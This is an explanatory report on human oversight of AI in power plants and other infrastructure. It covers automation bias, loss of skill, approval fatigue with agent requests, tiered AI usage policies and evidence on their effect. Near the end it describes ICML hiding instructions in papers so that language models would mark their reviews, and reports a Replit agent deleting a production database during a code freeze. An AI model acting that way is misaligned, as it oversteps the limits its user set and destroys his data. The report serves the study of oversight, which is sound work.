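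A common trial design decides at random for each case whether to display the AI's advice. Operators who see the advice in half of the cases may carry habits from those cases into the others, so the AI influences the comparison cases too. Wang and Baiocchi show that this biases the estimate of the AI's effect if people gradually become more trusting, grow tired of alerts or learn when the AI is reliable. They recommend assigning people rather than cases to groups that start and stop using the AI at different times, with some people using it throughout and others not at all. A utility with several control rooms could try this during a staged rollout, though it would need many operators for a precise answer.

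### Loss of skill

The most discussed evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI for spotting growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after.

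The drop was statistically significant, but the AI may not have caused it. The study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't isolate the skilling effect that Wang and Baiocchi define. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI, against 795), and busier doctors might find fewer growths. Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have become less attentive without it rather than less able. Inattention could be easier to reverse, but it would be just as harmful to a patient examined during an outage.

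Control rooms have more reason than clinics to worry about this, because manual control is often their last resort. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep producing safely under manual control, without centralised control systems, for more than 48 hours. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* that only 15% answered yes, 34% said their sites were partially capable, and 40% did not know. In a separate, smaller survey, every security executive who answered expected production to continue after an attack that compromised all the company's IT.

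The survey shows that plants have little skill to spare, but it was about cyberattacks, so it doesn't show that AI has reduced anyone's skill. Of the respondents, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk. The executives also said that plant managers and frontline staff, who would run the plant by hand, were required to take part in exercises for attacks on industrial systems in only 58% of cases. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, points out that seven vendors sponsored the survey, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. The vendors have an interest in alarming results, but the 40% who didn't know could find out by running a drill.

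### Approving an AI agent's requests

AI agents create a new version of the problem because they may ask for permission many times in one task, for example before reading a file, running a command or changing a setting. If nearly all the requests are harmless, the person may start approving them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether a human reviewer is checking an AI agent's requests carefully. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 requests are harmful. An attentive reviewer who catches 18 of them and wrongly refuses five harmless ones approves 97.7% of all requests. A reviewer who refuses 23 requests at random has the same approval rate but catches, on average, less than one harmful request.

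The design of the approval screen probably affects whether reviewers catch errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Refusing an AI agent's permission request often takes extra effort too, because approving takes one click, while refusing means working out what the agent was trying to do and finding another way to do it.

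An operator can let an AI agent perform harmless actions, such as reading a maintenance log, without approval and block the most dangerous ones. Reviewers then see fewer requests, and each is more likely to need a decision, but nobody will review an action that the operator has wrongly classed as harmless.

### How well the remedies work

Explanations are the most popular remedy for overseers missing AI errors, but the evidence for them is weak. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong, and did not improve accuracy over showing only the AI's answer and confidence level. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations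 of the AI's reasoning did not eliminate the harm.

Citations had a similar effect in Chanda's dermatology study. When physicians started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. But when they started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if they thought no source supported the AI, and 35% of the time if they thought one did. The last two figures come from only 25 and 23 decisions. The physicians also judged the support themselves, so the sources may have seemed more convincing on questions where they were already unsure. An engineer who gets an AI recommendation with a link to the generator's manual should still check that the manual supports it.

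Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. They then have an independent view to compare with the AI's, and the operator has a record of when they changed their minds. Every physician in the dermatology study did this, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether deciding first made physicians less likely to defer to the AI. *AI Consilium* also summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues of AI as a first or second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but working with the AI was not automatically better than the AI alone. The order of the two opinions may therefore matter less than whether the person has information that the AI lacks.

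Showing a model's uncertainty could direct overseers' attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial designed to test this with 50 participants. Physicians learn how accurate the AI is in general and see a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Because they get both at once, the trial can measure only the combined effect. Confidence signals can also mislead, however they are displayed, because a model can be confidently wrong. After the change of grease described earlier, for example, the generator model could classify a failing bearing as healthy with high confidence.

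Training with planted errors would give operators practice at spotting bad advice. An instructor could insert a recommendation to raise the load on a generator with a hot bearing and see who objects. But Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which early mistakes by an algorithm made people sceptical of its later advice. The training could therefore lower *m* and raise *o*, and the cadets' results show that the two don't necessarily improve together. The exercise should include plenty of correct recommendations and score both kinds of mistake.

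Operators can also reduce *e* by having software check the AI's advice before a person sees it. Abbas and colleagues built such a check into their formaldehyde plant. The AI panel displayed an exact setting only if it fell within a range calculated by a separate model based on expert knowledge. Otherwise, participants saw only the range. The check doesn't depend on anyone's attention, although it can't catch a wrong setting within the range.

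Planted errors are also the most direct way for a facility to test its own overseers, provided that the software stops any error they approve from reaching the equipment. By the same calculation as for failure-free tests, overseers who catch 29 planted errors in a row show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 10% of such errors. To show that they wrongly override fewer than 0.5% of correct outputs, they would have to review 598 correct outputs without overriding any. The planted errors should resemble the model's real mistakes, including failures to raise an alarm, because an overseer who spots every absurd setting may still overlook a plausible one.

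## What an AI usage policy contains and how it is enforced

Overseers can check only the AI systems they know about. If a technician photographs a fault screen and asks a chatbot on a personal phone what to do, nobody has validated the chatbot for that purpose or is monitoring it. An AI usage policy can forbid this, but a written rule alone can't stop the technician from sending the photograph, so the policy also needs technical limits.

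### The inventory and its owners

The policy should start with a list of the organisation's AI systems. An operator can acquire AI without deciding to. CISA points out that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. A software update could also add an AI feature to equipment already in use. Operators can look for such features by asking vendors for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and by checking network logs for connections to AI services.

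The entry for the generator model might record its supplier and version, the data it reads, its approved purpose and the decisions its output affects. CISA recommends involving senior leaders, OT and IT specialists, and cybersecurity staff in governing AI. Those groups can agree on the rules, but a committee can't respond to an alarm at night, so the entry should also name an owner with the authority to switch the model off.

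Small operators may not have enough people for all these roles. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reports that many infrastructure providers, especially in the water sector, have very small security budgets and no dedicated security staff. One person may have to own several systems, but someone else should still approve them.

### Tiers of use

Treating every use of AI alike would either bury harmless requests in paperwork or let dangerous ones through too easily. NRECA, the trade association for US electric cooperatives, added a matrix of risk tiers to its sample AI policy in 2026. A system's tier affects how much assessment, staff training and oversight it needs. Here is an invented set of tiers for the organisation that runs the generator:

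| Tier | What an unnoticed error could do | Who approves the use | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Waste staff time | Line manager | Approved tool, basic training, and a person who reads the output before using it |
| Medium | Cause avoidable cost or downtime | Head of operations | Validation on the plant's own data, drift monitoring and training for the specific system |
| High | Injure someone, damage equipment or interrupt supply | Plant manager and safety engineer | All of the above, plus independent limits, a tested fallback, and human approval or supervision |
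| Forbidden | Disable or weaken a safety function | Nobody | None |

The tiers apply to uses rather than products because the same language model could be harmless for drafting emails and dangerous for deciding whether a machine is safe to open. CISA says operators "almost certainly should not" use language models for safety decisions in OT. This wording leaves a little room for exceptions, but a plant can adopt a stricter rule, which is also easier to follow. The rule should list the decisions it covers, such as bypassing an alarm, changing the setting of an emergency trip or declaring equipment safe to work on.

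### Sensitive data under three published policies

Three organisations with published AI usage policies would not all give the same answer to an employee who asked to use an AI tool to summarise a confidential diagram of an electrical substation.

MRO, one of the regional organisations that oversee the reliability of the North American power grid, lets its staff use approved generative AI tools, but only with public data. The employee therefore can't upload the diagram. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission, a state regulator, would also forbid this. Its staff must not upload trade secrets, security information or private customer details to any AI system, even if the provider promises in its user agreement not to save the data or train on it.

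The U.S. Department of the Interior (2026) allows generative AI for both public and sensitive data. Its policy sets a "trust boundary" around data and treats any sharing or processing outside an approved boundary as a leak. For example, an employee working with a sensitive diagram could use a tool approved for such data inside the boundary, but not one that would send the diagram outside it.

A flat ban is easier to follow because employees don't have to judge a vendor's promises. It would restrict a power company more than it restricts MRO or the Minnesota commission, though, because most of the documents that describe a plant are confidential. The trust boundary permits more uses, but someone has to check where each tool sends and stores data, and check again whenever the product changes.

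An operator could also set different rules for different kinds of data. CISA warns that engineering configuration data, such as network diagrams, equipment inventories and control logic, has lasting value to attackers. Process readings, such as pressures and voltages, are shorter-lived, but a model trained on them may retain them in statistical form for much longer. The generator's owner might therefore let an outside forecasting service receive temperature readings, on condition that the vendor doesn't train on them, but keep all diagrams in-house.

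### Three requests worked through the tiers

Asking a language model to summarise a generator's 400-page manual is a low-tier use if the manual is public and the tool is on the approved list. If the manual contains the plant's own control logic, the data rules also apply, and a technician needs a tool inside the trust boundary.

The summary could still contain a wrong number, such as a bearing temperature limit of 120°C when the limit in the manual is 110°C. Setting an alarm by the wrong figure could do harm, so the policy can allow technicians to use summaries to find the right page but require them to take any figure that affects the equipment from the manual itself.

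Using AI to rank 100 generators by how urgently they need repair is a medium-tier use if a bad ranking could delay a repair and cause a costly breakdown, and a high-tier use if the breakdown could injure someone. The predictive model from earlier sections could qualify for this use once it passes validation at the plant. A chatbot that reads the maintenance records would not qualify, because nobody has measured how many failing generators it puts near the bottom of the list.

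The approval should also specify what the planner may do with the ranking. If the company later cancels inspections of the lowest-ranked machines, the use needs a new approval and probably a higher tier, because those inspections would have caught some of the faults the model missed.

**Changing a control setpoint.** A setpoint is a controller's target value. Suppose an engineer wants an AI agent to raise the generator's output from 72 to 76 megawatts. An error could damage the machine or disrupt supply, so this is a high-tier use. It is safest for the agent to propose the change and the engineer to check and enter it. The agent could make the change itself only within the 60 to 80 megawatt range from the earlier example, and only if a separate controller enforced that range and a person could stop the agent.

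If the engineer instead wants the agent to raise the temperature at which the emergency trip shuts down the generator, the policy forbids it. Both requests involve changing a setpoint, so the approver needs to know which value will change, by how much, and whether a person or the AI will make the change.

### Training, incidents and exceptions

Training can be short for low-tier uses. According to the American Public Power Association, GUC, a public utility, has one preferred and approved tool, Microsoft Copilot, and its leaders recorded a video on how to use it. The utility's advice includes always reading what the AI produces. People who approve setpoint changes need more training, including practice handling wrong recommendations for their own equipment.

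The policy should require staff to report problems even if they caused no damage, such as a wrong recommendation that a technician rejected, a diagram sent to an outside tool, or an AI feature that appeared after an update. The EU AI Act's reporting duties do not cover near misses, so an internal rule may be the only way to collect reports of them.

Exceptions need a procedure, or people under pressure will improvise. Suppose a storm is approaching and the control room wants to use a demand forecast that is still in shadow mode. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for banks, says an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A utility could also require a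 named approver and an expiry date, so that an exception for one storm doesn't become permanent, but it should allow no exceptions for the forbidden tier.

### Conditions on vendors

Some of these rules depend on information that only the vendor has. Besides the duty to disclose improper advice and the operator's right to disable AI features, CISA suggests that contracts require vendors to describe a product's AI features and state where the models run. Vendors should also follow the operator's rules on how its data is sent, where it is stored and whether they may train models on it.

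CISA also suggests asking whether the product can work on the operator's premises or without continuous internet access. The answer affects safety as well as secrecy, because a generator controller that depends on a distant server could lose its AI in the same storm that damages the grid.

Vendors may refuse to share their code, training data or methods. The Federal Reserve acknowledges this problem in its guidance but still expects banks to have vendor models validated, by their own staff or outsiders, and to monitor the models' performance. A power company can also check a vendor's model by testing it on data the vendor has never seen. A small utility may have little power to negotiate, but NRECA's sample policy at least includes language for reviewing vendors' products, so each cooperative doesn't have to write its own.

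### Turning written rules into technical limits

Software and network design can enforce many of the rules without relying on anyone's memory or goodwill. Each limit leaves some gaps:

| Written rule | Technical limit | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI only for approved tasks | Accounts with the minimum rights for each task | Misuse of the rights that remain |
| Test before live use | Separate test and production systems | Faults that appear only in live conditions |
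| AI may read plant data but not send commands | One-way data flow out of the control network | A person acting on bad advice |
| Keep engineering diagrams in-house | Filters on outgoing data | A photograph taken with a personal phone |
| Make every AI action traceable | A separate, logged identity for each AI system | Harm that occurs before anyone reads the log |
| The operator can turn AI off | A switch under the operator's control | Failures in other functions that depend on the AI |

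A usage policy limits an AI agent to the access its task requires. An agent that ranks repairs needs to read maintenance records, but it doesn't need to edit them or reach a generator's controller. If it runs under a planner's account, it may inherit rights it doesn't need.

An operator can limit what an AI agent does by limiting its tools, because an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have, even if it misunderstands an instruction. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes how the French grid operator RTE, where both researchers work, could do this. Picault and Goubet built an interface that gives AI agents 34 tools for working with a grid simulator, including some that inspect the simulated network, modify it and test whether it could withstand the loss of a component. They argue that the available tools should depend on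 the user's role. For example, staff who operate the grid should not have the tools that planners use to modify its structure.

Picault and Goubet also want audit logs and explicit human validation of critical actions. In preliminary tests, an agent completed a multi-step analysis of the loss of a power line. The tests did not check whether the access controls would hold, and the role-based tools are still a design goal.

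A usage policy should keep test systems separate from live ones. The agent's test account should have no working password for the live plant, because a mistyped address could otherwise send a test command there. CISA also warns against exposing production data in test environments, which often have weaker protection.

CISA prefers designs in which the control network pushes data out and the AI has no persistent connection back in. For the generator, the historian could copy its readings to an intermediate server every minute. The ranking model would read from that server and display its results on the office network. An operator can enforce the one-way flow with a data diode, a device that physically transmits in only one direction. An attacker who took over the ranking model would then have no route through it to the generator.

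This works for summarising manuals and ranking repairs, but an AI that changes a setpoint needs a path into the control network. The operator can keep that path very narrow with a small gateway that passes only a single number to the controller, never a language model's text. The gateway could accept the number from only one account, reject anything outside 60 to 80 megawatts and limit how often the number may change.

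CISA recommends connecting AI tools to data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive material in prompts and outputs. As in fault detection, the events it looks for are rare, so even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose staff send 10,000 prompts a week, ten of which contain confidential diagrams. A filter that catches 90% of those but also blocks 1% of harmless prompts would stop nine leaks and about 100 legitimate requests. Staff whose prompts are often blocked by mistake may use AI on their phones instead, so the filter needs tuning, and the approved tool needs to be good enough that people want to use it.

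**Logged identities.** Giving an agent its own identity in the logs, as recommended earlier for monitoring, also keeps its mistakes from being attributed to an engineer. Al-Refai and colleagues include tamper-evident logs, traceable tool use and versioned policies among the requirements for accountability. Investigators need the policy versions to know which rules applied on the day of an incident.

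The operator should test the AI system's off switch in a drill to find out, for example, whether turning off the repair ranking also blanks the screen that displays bearing temperatures.

### AI developers' usage policies

An operator that uses a commercial language model must also follow the developer's rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, 2026, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" and list critical infrastructure among those areas. A copy printed in November 2025 had "decisions" instead of "actions". The new wording covers actions, decisions, transactions and other steps that materially affect people's safety or access to essential services, among other interests.

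This rule clearly allows an AI to summarise a manual or propose a setpoint for an engineer to review. It is less clear whether an agent may adjust the output by itself within a range that people approved in advance, because the policy doesn't specify whether reviewing the range counts as reviewing each action. OpenAI can grant exceptions to specific partners, so an operator could ask OpenAI before building such a system.

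Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets conditions for hardware that acts on a model's output without human approval, including industrial equipment that could injure workers or the public if it malfunctioned. A qualified person must be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic is lost. The equipment itself, or a controller independent of the model, must enforce any operating limits, such as temperature or pressure. The conditions don't apply if a qualified person reviews commands before they run, or if the AI only monitors equipment. The policy's current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas.

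These conditions closely match the safeguards for a high-tier setpoint change. But the policy is ambiguous about power stations. Its main rule on critical infrastructure bans disrupting it or gaining unauthorised access to it, but a later reminder describes the ban as covering "actions related to" critical infrastructure, which, taken literally, could rule out even authorised control of a generator. The policy also states that it does not categorically prohibit use by any industry, so the narrower reading of the ban seems more likely. An operator should get written confirmation of which reading applies.

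A narrower rule in Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* prohibits unsupervised automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk domains. Its examples of such domains include employment and healthcare but not infrastructure.

The choice of supplier can therefore affect which designs are allowed. Suppliers can also change their rules or cut off access. OpenAI announced its latest changes on October 21, 30 days before they took effect, and Anthropic can suspend customers it suspects of violations. An operator needs someone to track these changes, and it needs a fallback in case the service stops. The suppliers' terms don't apply to a predictive model that the operator built without their services and runs on its own computers.

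### Model-risk guidance for banks

Banks have had formal guidance on managing models for much longer than most infrastructure operators. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with a shorter framework that scales oversight to risk. A model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business its output affects. More material models warrant more rigorous oversight. A bank may only need to identify immaterial models and watch for changes that would make them material.

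A utility could apply the same idea to its tiers. A ranking model for 100 generators has more exposure than a model for one, and deciding when to shut machines down is a more serious purpose than deciding when to order parts. Under the guidance, banks should also consider risks that models share. If a utility's ranking model and load controller both rely on the same temperature sensor, reviewers who approve each separately would miss the chance that they fail together.

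Another useful principle is "effective challenge", critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. An approver may have the expertise but lack the independence if they report to the manager who bought the system.

The guidance covers traditional statistical models and other AI models but excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. Banks must still decide on appropriate controls for those systems under their general risk management. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency said the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

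The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law.

### What Articles 4 and 26 of the AI Act require

Article 4 of the EU AI Act concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way. It has applied since February 2, 2025, according to a timeline by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. It covers deployers, the organisations that use AI systems under their own authority, as well as providers. It also applies to systems that the high-risk rules don't cover, such as a chatbot that summarises manuals.

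The 2026 amendment weakened this duty. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of it, taking account of people's experience and the context in which they will use the AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The Commission had proposed removing the direct duty, but Parliament insisted on keeping it in this form, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A plant could probably comply by running a sensible training programme, even if one of its operators learned little from it.

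Article 26 sets the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. These duties apply to infrastructure safety components from December 2027. Springlex's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) reproduces the 2024 wording, under which deployers must take measures to ensure they use a system according to its instructions and must give the overseers they assign the necessary support. Deployers that control the input data must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, according to Blue Note Logic's summary of the article. The European Commission's page on the article adds that public authorities must check that the system is in the EU's database where registration is required, and may not use it if it is missing.

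A usage policy can turn most of these duties into routine checks by recording the instructions, the overseers and the data sources in the inventory. Deciding which systems the article covers is harder. The repair-ranking model probably falls outside it, for the same reason as the original generator system. It is less clear whether the article covers an AI that controls the generator's load, because the Act's definition of a safety component also includes components whose failure endangers people or property. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

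The answer can also change after purchase. According to EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a deployer that modifies a system can become its provider. If the generator's owner adapted the ranking model to shut machines down in an emergency, the owner might have to meet the provider's duties on data, accuracy and monitoring. The policy should therefore require a new approval for any change of purpose, even if the software stays the same.

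## Whether usage policies change behaviour and prevent failures

A written policy prevents a failure only if staff know the rule, they follow it when they otherwise would not have, and the rule covers the action that would have done the harm. Suppose careless use of AI would cause 40 harmful incidents a year at a large utility with no policy. If the staff involved know the rule in 80% of these cases, follow it in three quarters of those, and the rule forbids the harmful step in half of what remains, the policy prevents 40 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 12 incidents. The other 28 still happen. (All of these figures are invented.)

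Researchers have measured knowledge and compliance much more often than harm, and mostly in offices, universities and hospitals.

### Whether staff know the rules

The largest survey of employees is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, about two thirds of whom had jobs, between November 2024 and January 2025. KPMG, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, helped fund the study, but a University of Melbourne team carried it out independently.

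Two in five employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, with 34% reporting a policy that guided its use and 6% reporting a ban. Another 41% said there was no policy, and 19% didn't know. Among people who use AI at work, 56% said they had used it without knowing whether they were allowed to.

In a Gallup survey of more than 23,000 US workers, 23% did not know whether their employer had introduced AI, according to HR Dive. These workers are unlikely to know which AI tools their employer has approved.

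### What employees admit to

Almost half of the AI users in Gillespie's survey admitted to breaking their organisation's policies or guidelines on AI. For example, 48% had put company information such as financial, sales or customer data into a public AI tool. These figures include people who answered "rarely", so an employee who once pasted in a sales table counts the same as one who does it daily.

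Such behaviour was most common where employers had banned generative AI:

| Employer's policy, according to the employee | Share who reported such behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ban on generative AI | 67% |
| Policy that guides its use | 56% |
| No policy | 33% |
| Employee unsure | 38% |

Gillespie and colleagues take this as a sign that outright bans may be ineffective, but the figures cover only employees who use AI, and an effective ban would shrink that group. If 30 of 100 employees used AI under a ban and 80 of 100 used it at a company with no policy, the rates in the table would mean that about 20 employees uploaded company data under the ban and 26 without a policy. The ban would have reduced the number of people leaking data, even though a higher share of the remaining users did so.

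Some employees do obey rules against using AI at work. Of the 27% who never used it there, 14% (about 4% of all employees) gave as a reason that it was not approved or allowed.

The cause could also run the other way, because a leak can lead to a ban. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after it found that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, as *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) recounts. ("Shadow AI" is a common name for AI that staff use without approval.)

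The survey included employees in energy and utilities. After the researchers accounted for how often people used AI, they found no differences between industries in inappropriate or complacent use. This gives some reason to apply the results to infrastructure operators, although the samples were not representative of each industry and the survey did not distinguish control-room staff from office staff.

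### What self-reports hide

People may not admit to breaking a rule, even in an anonymous survey. In Gillespie's survey, 57% of AI users said they had concealed their use, for example by presenting AI-generated work as their own.

People may not admit to using AI when asked. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) paid 720 online workers to summarise medical abstracts, then asked whether they had used ChatGPT. The researchers found strong evidence of AI use by 31 workers, such as an impossibly fast answer or text carried over from ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted it. The workers may have feared losing their pay, so employees in an anonymous survey could be more honest.

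A rule can also reduce admitted AI use more than actual use. Among workers who could copy text freely, a direct request not to use AI cut admitted use from 15.8% to 3.0%. A classifier trained to recognise AI-written summaries estimated that actual use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. Each group had about 80 people, and the request did not reduce admissions in every version of the task, so this evidence is tentative. Still, a utility that surveys its staff before and after introducing a policy could mistake a drop in reporting for compliance.

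### Surveys of industrial companies

Surveys closer to infrastructure have mostly come from vendors, and their respondents are managers. Cority, which sells workplace safety software, surveyed 2,000 senior leaders, and 95% reported that employees were using unapproved AI tools, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Unsanctioned AI Use Rising Among Global EHS Teams* (2026). A leader with 500 staff could truthfully report this if only one of them used such tools, so the figure doesn't show what share of employees do. Cority also benefits if companies worry about unapproved tools.

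Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026) covers more than 175 decision makers at utilities in 19 countries. They can describe their companies' plans but may not know what a technician does with a personal phone. Cisco also sells network equipment to utilities.

Employee polls have similar weaknesses. A consultancy surveyed only US desk workers who had a degree and had already used AI for work, and 28% said they would use AI even if their employer banned it (Security Magazine, 2025). HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that 76% of 1,020 employees in an online poll used AI tools they had found themselves. Neither poll gives a rate for plant operators.

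Most unapproved AI use appears to be office work. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about critical infrastructure, lists drafting documents, reviewing code and analysing data among the reported uses. It also lists support for operational decisions, which would matter much more in a plant. An example is a generator technician asking a chatbot about a fault code.

### The UC San Diego Health phishing trial

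Training is the usual remedy when staff don't know or follow a rule. In Gillespie's survey, employees with AI training reported more inappropriate or complacent use than those without it (63% compared with 46%), though they also checked AI output more critically. People who get training may already have more tempting uses for AI, so a survey can't show what effect the training had.

Randomised trials of phishing training come closer to an answer. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, and many employers send fake ones to test their staff. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system.

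The hospital system assigned employees at random to five groups and sent everyone a fake phishing email each month. Employees in the control group who clicked the link saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either general or specific to the email and either static or interactive.

Training lowered the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points, or about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails. Failure rates varied far more with the wording of the email, from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

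One reason for the small effect is that few people paid attention to the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who were offered one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with, although employees who completed static training showed no such benefit.

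UC San Diego Health also requires annual security training, which employees can't just close. Employees who had completed it recently did no better than those who had completed it many months earlier. This evidence is weaker than the trial's because employees did not take the course at random times.

Other trials have had disappointing results. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), 801 people who saw a training page after clicking on a fake email went on to click on two or more in total, compared with 647 in a control group that made up half of the participants. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain and Jost (2024) found a benefit but attributed it to the periodic reminder rather than the training content, which employees rarely read.

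These results apply only partly to AI policies. A phishing email tricks a busy person into a split-second mistake, while a technician who uploads a diagram usually knows what they are doing, so an AI rule could be easier to follow. It could also be harder, because breaking it saves the technician time, whereas a person who clicks on a phishing link gains nothing. In both cases, a record of completed training is probably poor evidence that staff behave differently. Comparing trained staff with an untrained group, as the hospital system did, would give an operator better evidence.

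### A randomised ban on AI in peer review

The most direct test of an AI policy comes from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its reviewers recommend which submitted papers to accept, and some use language models to help. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared a complete ban on language models with a policy that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge a paper or draft the review.

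Among reviewers willing to work under either policy, the organisers randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to limited use. The researchers ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, software that detects AI-written text. It classified 48.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under limited use. The ban therefore changed behaviour, but about half of the reviews under it still appeared to contain AI text. Pangram makes mistakes, so the true rate of violations is uncertain.

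In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the limited policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Common reasons were workload, time pressure and uncertainty about what was allowed. Almost 10% of the reviewers surveyed were unsure which policy had applied to them, despite reminders displayed on every paper. The rule did influence many of the reviewers who abstained. Of those who explained why they hadn't used AI, 62% mentioned complying with the policy.

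The conference also tried to catch violators by hiding instructions in the papers that would make a language model insert two unusual phrases into its output. The chance of any false match among the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban was about one in 10,000. The check flagged around 1.5% of these reviews, and the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the ban. The check could catch only reviewers who gave the whole file to a language model and kept both phrases, so its low rate is consistent with the much higher rate of admitted use.

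The choice of policy had almost no effect on the conference's decisions. In a separate comparison, the organisers randomly assigned to the ban 10% of the papers whose authors were open to either policy. They accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the rest, and average scores were nearly identical. Kim and Deng's team could not isolate the effect of AI because reviewers in both groups used it. A rule can change how people work without changing the outcome, so utilities have reason to measure failures as well as compliance.

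### Requests, obstacles and warnings

The experiment with online workers tested a written rule together with a technical obstacle. Here are its estimates of how many workers used AI:

| | Workers could copy text | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 24.1% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.8% |

In a July 2023 experiment, a rule against AI use and a technical obstacle to copying each reduced workers' estimated AI use by about one eighth, while the two together cut it by more than 40%. A vaguer request for workers to use their own words had little effect. These results support combining rules with technical limits, but considerable AI use remains when the obstacle is weak. Newer AI tools can also read a screen without any copying.

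The measures also had drawbacks. Workers who received the direct request wrote summaries with fewer of the essential keywords. Veselovsky and colleagues also point out that disabling copying removes a useful sign of AI use, which makes people who get around the restriction harder to detect.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested telling survey participants that the researchers needed real people's opinions and having them agree not to use AI. Suspected AI use was 0% among these 50 people, compared with 8% in the ordinary version of the survey, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the rule of three, finding no cases among 50 people is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%.

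Warnings may work better when they appear just as someone is about to share data. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), students used a simulated ChatGPT with or without a panel that pointed out sensitive information as they went. Students with the panel were less likely to disclose it. A utility could build a similar warning into its approved tool, so that engineers see the rule before they send a network diagram. Engineers under time pressure might learn to dismiss the warning, and a short study of students can't rule that out.

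A utility could test this by showing the warning to a random half of its departments and counting how many confidential files each half tries to send. Its outgoing-data filter would already record most of these attempts, so the utility wouldn't have to rely on what employees report.

### The Replit database deletion

Whether policies prevent harm is the hardest part to study because nobody observes the failures that rules prevented, but incidents do show where rules failed.

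In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building software with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, during which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent to show him all proposed changes first. In posts that SFist (2025) reproduces, he reported that the agent had deleted his entire production database, the live data the software runs on.

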